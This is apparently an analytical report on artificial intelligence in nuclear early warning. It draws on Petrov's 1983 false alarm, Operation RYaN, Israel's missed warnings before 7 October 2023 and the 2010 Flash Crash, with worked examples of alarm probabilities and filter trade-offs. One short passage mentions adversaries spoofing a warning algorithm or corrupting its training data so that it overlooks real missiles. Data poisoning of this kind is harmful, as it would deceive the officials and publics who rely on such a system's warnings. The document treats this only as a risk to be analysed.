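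Spreading out the launchers can make a crisis more dangerous. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime, where they are fixed targets, so he regards a surprise attack in peacetime as the most feasible kind. Once a crisis begins, sending the launchers out protects them, but the rival may see this as preparation for war. A rival considering an attack also has a reason to strike before the launchers leave.

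### Insecure states and risky automation

Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with automation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear bombers without crews. Horowitz thinks Russia's weaker conventional forces may explain its interest, since it might have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be similarly tempted.

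Two countries can't establish a general rule, and Russia differs from the United States in other ways. For example, Horowitz suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their soldiers. China is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Chernavskikh and Palayer write in the SIPRI study that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to fears that advanced American conventional weapons could threaten its deterrent. Yet China has endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. An insecure state can evidently build more missiles instead of automating the ones it has, which may be safer but can weaken arms-race stability.

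The theory also implies that, although the United States is secure enough to be careful with AI in its own nuclear forces, its sensors and precision weapons may make other states less careful with AI in theirs. The United States would find it hard to give up this equipment because, according to the Belfer Center brief, modern armies also need it to fight conventional wars. It will therefore keep improving the equipment whether or not it intends to threaten anyone's nuclear weapons.

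Ukraine's war with Russia is an example of this overlap. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-enabled drones to hit both Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and Russian radars that warn of nuclear attack. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drone attacks among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

A state that doubts its weapons can survive an attack may change its behaviour even if they are safe. Pimpale expects governments that lose faith in their deterrent to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning, even before a rival has finished its satellites and interceptors. The rival would find it hard to reassure them. It can't show the limits of its tracking without helping them hide, and it would deny being able to find their submarines whether or not it could. The rival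 may also be wrong about its own abilities. Horowitz worries that overconfidence in AI surveillance could lead states to take more risks in a crisis.

Suppose a state plans to retaliate only after a nuclear explosion, but then comes to believe that its rival's AI can find all its launchers, so it switches to launch on warning. A false alarm could now start a nuclear war, even if the rival's AI couldn't find any of them.

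## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. He was right, but specialists still disagree about how close the world came to war.

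### What Petrov saw

In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike".

Petrov's job was to register launches and inform his commanders, and the rules required him to rely on the computer. But another group of operators told him they had seen no missiles. He also found the alert suspiciously clear. It had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he doubted that a real signal could do so under those conditions.

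The small number of missiles also made Petrov doubt the alarm. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive. Geoffrey Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying, "You can do little damage with just five missiles." He also knew that the system had flaws, and according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess.

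Stanislav Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had exploded. Thirty years later, he said that the odds that night that the alarm was real had been 50-50.

Petrov's reasons are less certain than his decision. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that he said in some interviews that the rules forbade him to use the other operators' observations, and in others that those observations helped him decide.

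### How sunlight looked like missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko and carried infrared sensors to detect the heat of missile engines. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow can look similar. Forden explains that, to avoid confusing the two, Soviet engineers pointed the sensors at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. The long path through the atmosphere would also weaken any reflected sunlight.

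That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensors. The software could not handle the reflections, according to Pavel Podvig (2002) in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*.

Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the year before. If so, the alarm was a case of distribution shift, even though Oko used no machine learning. The engineers had designed the system to ignore ordinary reflections, and it failed when a highly unusual one occurred.

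The system was also immature. Podvig reports that only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days, and that software problems continued after Oko went on combat duty in 1982. A retired general told PIR Center that the system was still in trial operation in September 1983. The Soviet Union later added warning satellites in a different orbit, apparently so that at least one would always have a view free of glare. This addressed the glare problem but could not rule out other faults.

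### Whether he prevented a war

The BBC says that in the political climate of 1983 the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders, given a couple of minutes to respond to news of an attack, would have decided to strike back.

Petrov could not launch anything, and he could not have hidden the alarm by staying silent, because the system had already sent it to the General Staff. Other command centres would also have assessed it. PIR Center describes a main warning centre that checked satellite alarms against data from other sensors before anyone informed the leadership.

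Soviet war plans are a further reason for doubt. The Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. After a confirmed warning, a preliminary command would have made the forces ready to fire, but they would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig also finds that Soviet planners gave early warning the limited role of detecting a large attack and did not require it to spot isolated launches.

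The sceptics have the better argument about procedure, so Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly. But nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done under those procedures if he had reported the attack as real. The false alarm was also unusually easy to doubt because it showed only five missiles. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake if the glare had looked like hundreds of incoming ones.

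American officers had already faced a false alarm about a larger attack. In November 1979 their screens showed a massive Soviet strike, because someone had mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the warning computer. At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes the officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200, and officers again checked the raw data.

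False alarms can also frighten the other side. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on these incidents, reports that Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" after the 1979 alarm.

### How much an alarm proves

When attacks are rare, an alarm from even a very accurate warning system can be almost certainly false. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 nights without an attack, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in a million. In a billion nights there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would therefore be about 1 per cent (990 out of 100,990).

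Now suppose a crisis has raised the nightly chance of attack to 1 in 1,000. In a million such nights there would again be 1,000 attacks and 990 correct alarms, but only about 100 false ones. An alarm from the same system would now mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

If p is the chance of attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p)). With these invented rates, Petrov's 50-50 estimate would imply that he had put the chance of an attack that night at about 1 in 10,000 before the alarm.

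The number of missiles an alarm shows also affects how likely it is to be real. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 100 does. In the crisis example, seeing five missiles lowers the chance of a real attack from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent, while seeing hundreds raises it to about 95 per cent. Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion in 1979, when American screens falsely showed a large attack.

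A second sensor is a better safeguard. If radars also detect 99 per cent of attacks, but show nothing by the time the missiles should be visible to them, the chance of attack in the crisis example falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. This assumes that no single fault affects both sensors. Podvig notes that Soviet planners wanted radars as well as satellites partly because the two rely on different physical principles.

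Fewer false alarms would clearly help, but operators would also have more reason to believe each one.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | False alarms on quiet nights | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

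The last two rows show why distribution shift is dangerous. Suppose a system raises a false alarm on one ordinary night in 100,000, but the unusual conditions of a crisis raise that rate to 1 in 1,000. Operators who trust the peacetime rate will think an alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack, when the true chance is 50 per cent.

### Training a machine on attacks that never happened

A machine-learning system learns to recognise missiles from examples. Developers have plenty of real data on quiet nights and some on launches, such as the Scuds that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, all of which American satellites detected. They have no recording of hundreds of nuclear missiles taking off together while the attacker tries to blind the sensors, so they have to simulate such an attack.

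A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. If Soviet engineers had trained a modern neural network on simulated satellite images but left out the alignment of September 1983, it might have made the same mistake as Oko. The network would also have been harder to repair than Oko, because machine-learning systems are opaque. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Fei Su, Wilfred Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who worries that this opacity would make people doubt a system's decisions in an emergency.

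Testing can't fully make up for missing data. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 nights, its owner would have to watch it run for about 30,000 nights, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Engineers can save time by replaying old sensor data, but that data won't include readings from a future crisis.

An enemy can deliberately look for errors like the one that happened by chance in 1983. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties could spoof a warning algorithm by feeding it signals that it misreads, or corrupt its training data. An attacker might, for example, train the system to overlook real missiles.

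Governments fear missed attacks as well as false alarms, and Su and colleagues think the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could lead states to automate more. For any detector, reducing one error tends to increase the other. A more sensitive setting might catch 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent, but make false alarms ten times as common. In the crisis example, an alarm would then mean only a 50 per cent chance of attack.

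### The case for using AI in early warning

The strongest argument for AI is that it could give leaders more time. Petrov took up to five minutes to decide, and if the attack had been real, the first missiles would have landed within about 23 minutes. Software that could do the same checks in one minute would have given Soviet leaders up to four minutes more. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate thought. Leaders who get a warning sooner have more chance to deliberate, so they are less likely to respond to a false alarm with a hasty strike.

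Machines also don't get tired or angry, and they work the same way whoever is on duty. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education. The others were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and he believed any of them would have reported an attack. If he was right, the human safeguard that night depended on his being on duty, whereas a well-designed program could run the same sceptical checks on every shift.

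AI could also make alarms more accurate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Rana Agahi, 2026) describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles and combine the result with data from other sensors. It could also look for readings that suggest broken equipment, which might help operators recognise a fault like the 1980 chip failure sooner.

Finally, Horowitz points out that armed forces have good reason to test such systems strictly. He says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military, and that armed forces can also train operators to question the machine. Hackers can get into many military computers, but he thinks commanders would be less willing to accept an algorithm that might fail without interference because its training data was inadequate.

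This is a good case for AI that helps humans find reasons to doubt an alarm. It is a weaker case for AI that tells them an attack has begun, because that judgement relies more on simulated data. Militaries also sometimes deploy systems before they are ready. Oko went on combat duty despite known problems, and according to an article on armscontrol.ru, Petrov believed investigators had tried to blame him rather than admit the military had rushed the hardware into service.

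Leaders may not get the time gained, either. Sethi accepts that AI could give them a fuller picture sooner, but expects faster analysis to also speed up the conflict and pressure them to decide quickly. Detecting an attack a minute sooner gives them no extra time to decide if the government plans to respond a minute earlier.

### Too much trust, too little trust

Whether AI makes early warning safer depends partly on how much its users trust it. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first (the automation bias period), then too little (the trust gap), and finally about as much as its performance warrants (calibration).

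People in a trust gap can reject technology that works well. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already reliable. This preference probably made their army less effective.

Horowitz considers calibration the safest stage and recommends training to reach it sooner. He adds that slightly too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, since it guards against automation bias.

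He presents the stages as a simplified model, and not every technology goes through them. Trust in DVD players, for example, grew steadily as they improved. A more serious problem is that early-warning officers get little of the feedback that calibration requires. A driver soon learns when a navigation app makes mistakes, but a warning officer may see a false alarm once in a career and will probably never see a real attack. Thousands of uneventful shifts can make the officer more confident in the system without providing any evidence of how it would perform in a war. Software updates could also change the system's behaviour faster than officers learned to judge it.

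The evidence for automation bias comes from outside nuclear warning. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants with an automated aid missed events that it had not pointed out (errors of omission) and followed its bad advice (errors of commission). In a warning centre, an error of omission could mean missing an attack, and an error of commission could mean believing in one that was not happening.

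The experiment is strong evidence that an aid can make people less attentive, because participants without it did the same task better. But a laboratory error has no serious consequences. The prospect of nuclear war might make an officer check more carefully, although it might also make him afraid to overrule the machine.

High stakes don't eliminate the problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes these incidents to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and aircraft. Like a nuclear warning officer, the crews had very little time and reason to fear that waiting would cost lives. But two incidents can't show how often crews correctly overruled the system, or how many mistakes they would have made without it.

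In 2024 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice from AI in national security decisions. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias, while greater knowledge and experience reduced it. Horowitz compares this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. The result supports his recommendation to train operators, but the participants were members of the public. The researchers also could not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so people who knew more may also have differed in other ways that made them more careful.

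These studies also suggest that combining data from many sensors can be dangerous. In 1979 American officers could compare the warning on their screens with raw data from satellites and radars. If AI merges the data into a single estimate, and officers stop looking at the separate sources, they lose the check that exposed the 1979 warning as false. A display that shows each sensor's evidence separately would reduce the risk, if officers had time to read it.

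### What is known about AI in warning systems in 2026

Governments reveal little about their nuclear warning systems, so outsiders know more about plans than about what is in use. According to Agahi, American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

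Experts disagree about how quickly militaries are adding AI to nuclear command systems. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to integrate AI into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though they mentioned some progress, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

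Both descriptions could be accurate, because AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command system. Sethi points out that AI is already used in the intelligence gathering and data processing that inform such decisions.

Sethi therefore proposes keeping the systems that issue launch orders physically separate from those that provide warning and advice. An error in the warning software then couldn't trigger a launch directly, though it could still lead people to order one.

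## Missed and invented warnings: Operation RYaN and 7 October 2023

Satellites can detect a missile only after launch. To learn of an attack days or weeks ahead, governments rely on intelligence reports and have to decide which ones matter. The Soviet Union and Israel made opposite mistakes. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence collected signs of an American attack that nobody was planning. In 2023 Israel had Hamas's attack plan on file and did little about it.

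### What RYaN collected

RYaN is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, announced the operation to its senior officers in May 1981. The KGB had no agent who could tell it that Washington had decided to attack, so it looked for preparations that would be hard to hide. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German secret police records to describe the resulting list. By 1986 the list contained 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Officers were to watch the White House car park, stocks in blood banks and the handling of important papers at the US National Archives.

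Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, argues that the list suited an earlier age, when armies needed time to mobilise. Some items, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war. A third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have attacked without such preparations.

East German intelligence reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the indicators. Fischer found no sign that it or the KGB had ranked them, given them numerical weights or decided how many would justify a warning. This matters because some indicators on a long list will nearly always appear. If each of the 226 had a 2 per cent chance of appearing by coincidence in any fortnight, independently of the rest, officers would see four or five on average. Only about one fortnight in a hundred would pass without any (0.98^226).

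### How the computer scored the danger

The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) reviewed the period in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret report declassified in 2015. The report describes a KGB computer model that did use weights.

1. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, with help from economists, military experts and the state planning agency.
2. The program combined 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.
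3. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.
4. The KGB considered 60 per cent safe and 70 per cent desirable. Below 40 per cent, it would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security.
5. Reports based on the model reportedly went to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, once a month.

By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Board did not know the individual elements, so nobody can check the calculation. Fischer's unweighted list and the Board's weighted model may have been different parts of the programme, one for spotting preparations and the other for measuring national power.

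The model measured strength but not hostile intent, and assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. Its score could therefore worsen without any change in American plans. If Soviet power grew by 2 per cent a year and American power by 4 per cent, a score of 60 would fall to 45 in about 15 years and to 40 in about 21.

The Board suspected that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found such a score persuasive. A partly censored passage of its report mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

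### Why officers reported signs they did not believe

In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on attack preparations every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the Advisory Board, none of the political officers in London who worked on these reports believed that an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station had nevertheless been sending alarmist reports because headquarters kept asking for them.

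Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the process a "vicious circle". Moscow asked for alarming signs, its officers supplied them, and Moscow became alarmed and asked for more. Each observation could be accurate, but Moscow did not receive the officers' own judgement that the observations meant nothing.

Adding up such reports makes the mistake worse. Suppose Moscow puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and thinks a station is twice as likely to send an alarming report if an attack is coming. If Moscow treats ten alarming reports as independent evidence, it will multiply the odds by 1,024 and conclude that an attack is about as likely as not. But if every station would have sent the same report whether or not an attack was coming, the chance is still 1 in 1,000.

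How often the circle ran this way is uncertain, because much of the story comes from Gordievsky. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, remembered the programme as mostly routine reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs. Such reports would have been fairly harmless.

### How close war came

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive, notes that the exercise would have matched several indicators on the KGB's list. 16,000 American troops had flown to Europe for the wider manoeuvres, and during the exercise staff put on protective suits and used a new format for nuclear orders.

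Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and some units used helicopters to move nuclear weapons out of storage. The Advisory Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to say how deeply. American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation.

The analyst Steve Blank later went further, claiming that computer models brought the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. A 2021 War on the Rocks article cites his claim but questions whether the danger was real. The historian Simon Miles rejects the claim. Drawing on archives across the former Soviet bloc, he finds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions had not yet been made. The services were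 still arguing over what to include in the list, and many officials distrusted the computers. Miles also points out that the link between RYaN and Able Archer rests on Gordievsky's testimony.

The National Security Archive maintains that the confrontation was dangerous and that historians should not dismiss it. This is compatible with much of Miles's account of the computer, because frightened commanders could have put aircraft on alert without consulting it, and there is no good evidence that anyone moved forces because of its score. RYaN is therefore better evidence that an organisation can manufacture warnings than that a computer nearly started a war.

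The Americans had a warning problem too. Leonard Perroots, an intelligence chief with the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against matching it. The Advisory Board thought this was the right decision but credited it to instinct, because nobody had told officers that the Soviets might be afraid. In 1984 American intelligence twice declared that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war, and the Board criticised the analysts for explaining away contrary evidence.

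### The warnings before 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian militant group that ruled Gaza, broke through the Israeli border, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman later spent five months reviewing 25 of the army's internal investigations, according to Ynet. It concluded that the army was taken by surprise even though it already had high-quality intelligence. That intelligence could have prompted an alert if analysts had handled it professionally, according to Israel National News's summary of the findings.

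The most important item was a Hamas invasion plan that the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". A second committee, led by the retired general Roni Numa, has examined what the army did with the plan. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports much of the testimony and some of Turgeman's findings.

| Warning | What the army did with it |
|---|---|
| 2018: intelligence found an early, fairly general version of the plan | Some senior officers who studied the later version did not know this one existed |
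| May 2022: intelligence obtained a detailed version | Most senior officers who discussed it saw a guide for building up forces, not a plan for an imminent attack |
| Two or three junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry it out | Their superiors did not adopt this view, though some of the warnings came again in the last weeks |
| In the year before the attack, Hamas improved its means of hitting observation systems and breaching the barrier | The army did not fully address these signs |

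One of the junior analysts was "V", a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. Hamas's training had convinced her that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper", as she wrote in an e-mail to senior intelligence officers. IDA, an American defence research institute, reprints the e-mail. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he did not hear of Jericho Wall until late October, after the war had begun.

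Ynet says military intelligence found the first version of the plan in 2018, but the German broadcaster DW reports the army's finding that military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021. The army may have meant the detailed plan rather than the first version. Numa's committee could investigate only the military, so its evidence is a poor guide to what political leaders knew or did.

### The fence and the assumptions behind it

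Commanders' assumptions explain more of this failure than faulty equipment does. The worst surprise attack that Israel's Southern Command had planned for involved several dozen attackers at six to eight crossing points. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, about 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches, and intelligence had dismissed Hamas's attack plan as unrealistic. Officers doubted the plan because it was much larger than the army's worst case, when its size should have made them question the worst case.

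In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to challenge its belief that Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of September 2023 and largely endorsed that belief. They were also studying mass protests at the border fence. Investigators later found that these protests had given Hamas cover to plant explosives along the fence.

Technology still contributed to the failure, because commanders trusted it. The Yeshiva World's *BRUTAL*, an account of the army's own investigation, lists among the army's misjudgements the belief that the high-tech fence would stop any attack. Relatively few companies of troops were guarding the border that morning, although a barrier that depended on sensors needed troops behind it in case the sensors failed. Hamas had prepared to strike the observation systems first, and it attacked under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones.

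The six causes listed by Turgeman's committee include a false picture of the threat, failure to engage with Jericho Wall, a flawed organisational culture and poor decisions during the final night. None of the six is a defect in a sensor or software. Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, thought even the army's own investigation had missed the root causes. According to Yehoshua in *October 7 was not an accident—it was a disease*, Sariel believed Israel had failed to see Hamas as an army and so let it stay on the border.

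### The price of fewer false alarms

An intelligence office would waste most of its time if it investigated every suspicion, so it has good reason to filter reports. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports, of which five are true warnings. Its old filter flags all five, along with 200 false alarms. A new filter cuts the false alarms to 20 but misses two of the true warnings.

| | Old filter | New filter | No report flagged |
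|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings flagged | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Missed warnings | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total errors | 200 | 22 | 5 |
| Share of flagged reports that are true | 2.4% | 13% | none flagged |

The new filter makes 89 per cent fewer errors, and each report it flags is five times as likely to be true. But a filter that flags nothing makes even fewer errors, so a developer who optimises a filter to minimise total errors pushes it towards flagging nothing.

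The remedy is to weight the two kinds of error by the harm they do. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed warning does M, the old filter does 200 units of harm and the new one does 20 + 2M. The new filter is better only if M is below 90. For Israel, a false alarm might have meant sending a few more companies to the border over a holiday, which would very likely have been less than a ninetieth as bad as the 7 October attack.

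In a nuclear crisis, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing an attack can be a mistake, because a false alarm that prompts a pre-emptive strike is as disastrous as a missed attack. The harm from a false alarm depends on the planned response, so a government that answers warnings with cautious, reversible steps can tolerate many more of them than one that plans to strike first.

The Advisory Board made a similar recommendation to American intelligence. Analysts should set out each plausible explanation of the evidence, estimate how likely it is, and judge how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 they might reasonably have thought Soviet fear was less likely than propaganda, but ignoring real fear would have been much more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear.

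The five true warnings may not be equally useful either. If only one of them reveals the plan, a filter that loses two at random has a 40 per cent chance of losing that one. The loss is unlikely to be random, because a filter based on previous raids will pass reports of another raid and may reject the first report of an invasion, as the officers who read Jericho Wall did without software.

### Four ways to lose a warning

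Filtering out true reports is the most direct way to miss a warning, and people did it long before computers. Machines make the errors more uniform. If five analysts each have a 40 per cent chance of independently rejecting a true report, all five will reject it about 1 per cent of the time (0.4^5). If they all rely on one program with the same error rate, that chance rises to 40 per cent. Analysts can also lose their independence by sharing an assumption, as the Israeli red teams seem to have done.

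Scoring only what can be measured is closer to a problem specific to machines, because a program, unlike a general, needs numbers. The KGB could give its model figures for economic output but had no reliable measure of American intentions. Yet Israel's general staff had a similar bias without any such model. It put most of its intelligence effort into Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets, partly because of shortcomings in earlier rounds of fighting, and paid less attention to the less tangible question of whether Hamas would invade.

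Staff cuts are the mechanism these cases support least. RYaN created jobs, as the KGB set aside 300 posts for a new division to run it and had trouble finding qualified people. Israel's thinly held border is a closer parallel, but it involved troops rather than the analysts who read warnings. Automation does make staff cuts more tempting, because it keeps routine work going without the people who might have noticed something odd.

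Organisations create the penalties for dissent, which can be informal. An officer can learn from repeated rebuffs that objecting is pointless. The London officers who objected to RYaN still worked in a station that added to Moscow's fears, and V's superiors could read her warning and carry on as before. A computer can strengthen this pressure if its score looks more scientific than a subordinate's doubts. The score can also be harder to challenge than a superior's judgement, because a superior can at least explain what evidence would change his mind.

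### Can better tools find the weak signals?

The best argument for filters is that nobody has time to investigate everything, so a filter that discards some true warnings can still increase the number that somebody investigates. Suppose the office in the example can investigate only 50 reports before an attack. If it picks 50 at random from the 205 flagged by the old filter, it will find 1.2 true warnings on average. With the new filter, it can investigate all 23 flagged reports and find three. The old filter finds more on average only if the office can investigate more than 123 reports.

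The office can do better by ranking reports instead of deleting them. After checking the 23 at the top, it could use its remaining 27 investigations on a random sample of the 182 the new filter rejected. This would find another 0.3 true warnings on average, and might also show the office what kind of report its filter tends to miss.

RYaN offers some evidence that systematic searching works. Jones thinks the full list of indicators makes the programme look more rational than earlier accounts did. Its watchers found two presidential aircraft equipped to operate during a nuclear war, which were part of a secret American programme to keep the government running. In 1987, four years after Able Archer 83, Soviet observers correctly reported that NATO's exercise that year simulated the move to war. Their 1983 reports are not available, so it is unclear whether their reporting had improved.

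Sources familiar with the Numa committee's discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its senior officers had known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years. Search software is good at tasks like linking a document from 2022 to an earlier version from 2018, which would not have required it to predict what Hamas's leaders intended.

This testimony came after the disaster, when everyone involved had reason to say that one more fact would have changed their mind. V, a sergeant, had already connected the plan to Hamas's exercises and told senior officers what she thought it meant. Software that reached the same conclusion would have helped only if those officers were more willing to believe it than to believe her.

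## Fast automated systems reacting to one another: the 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down over 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Trading programs drove both moves before anyone could work out what was happening, whereas Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to doubt his computer and the Israeli officers who read Hamas's plan had more than a year. Military analysts often use the Flash Crash to illustrate how a war between automated forces might start.

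### How the programs drove prices down

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Fears about Greek government debt had unsettled traders, and offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.

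1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They seldom hold more than a few thousand, so they soon began selling too.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts but reduced their own holdings by only about 2,000.
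4. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
5. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
6. The high-frequency traders began reselling the same contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 and kept about 200.
7. At 2:45:28, with offers to buy below 1 per cent of the morning's level, the exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds.

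When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and prices went up anyway.

The program followed its instructions. In a calm market, trading volume is a reasonable guide to how much other traders can absorb, but that afternoon much of the volume came from programs trading the same contracts among themselves. The fund had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

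A separate crisis in individual shares continued while the futures recovered. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Staff didn't know whether the data was wrong or some catastrophe had happened, and a significant number of firms stayed out of the market. Sell orders then met placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within about four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of the falling shares, but CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, notes that orders moved to other venues and prices kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

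### Disputes about the cause

Many critics rejected the regulators' emphasis on the fund's sale, and the futures exchange contested it too, as Fortune (2016) reports. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers on 6 May. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell E-Minis before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time.

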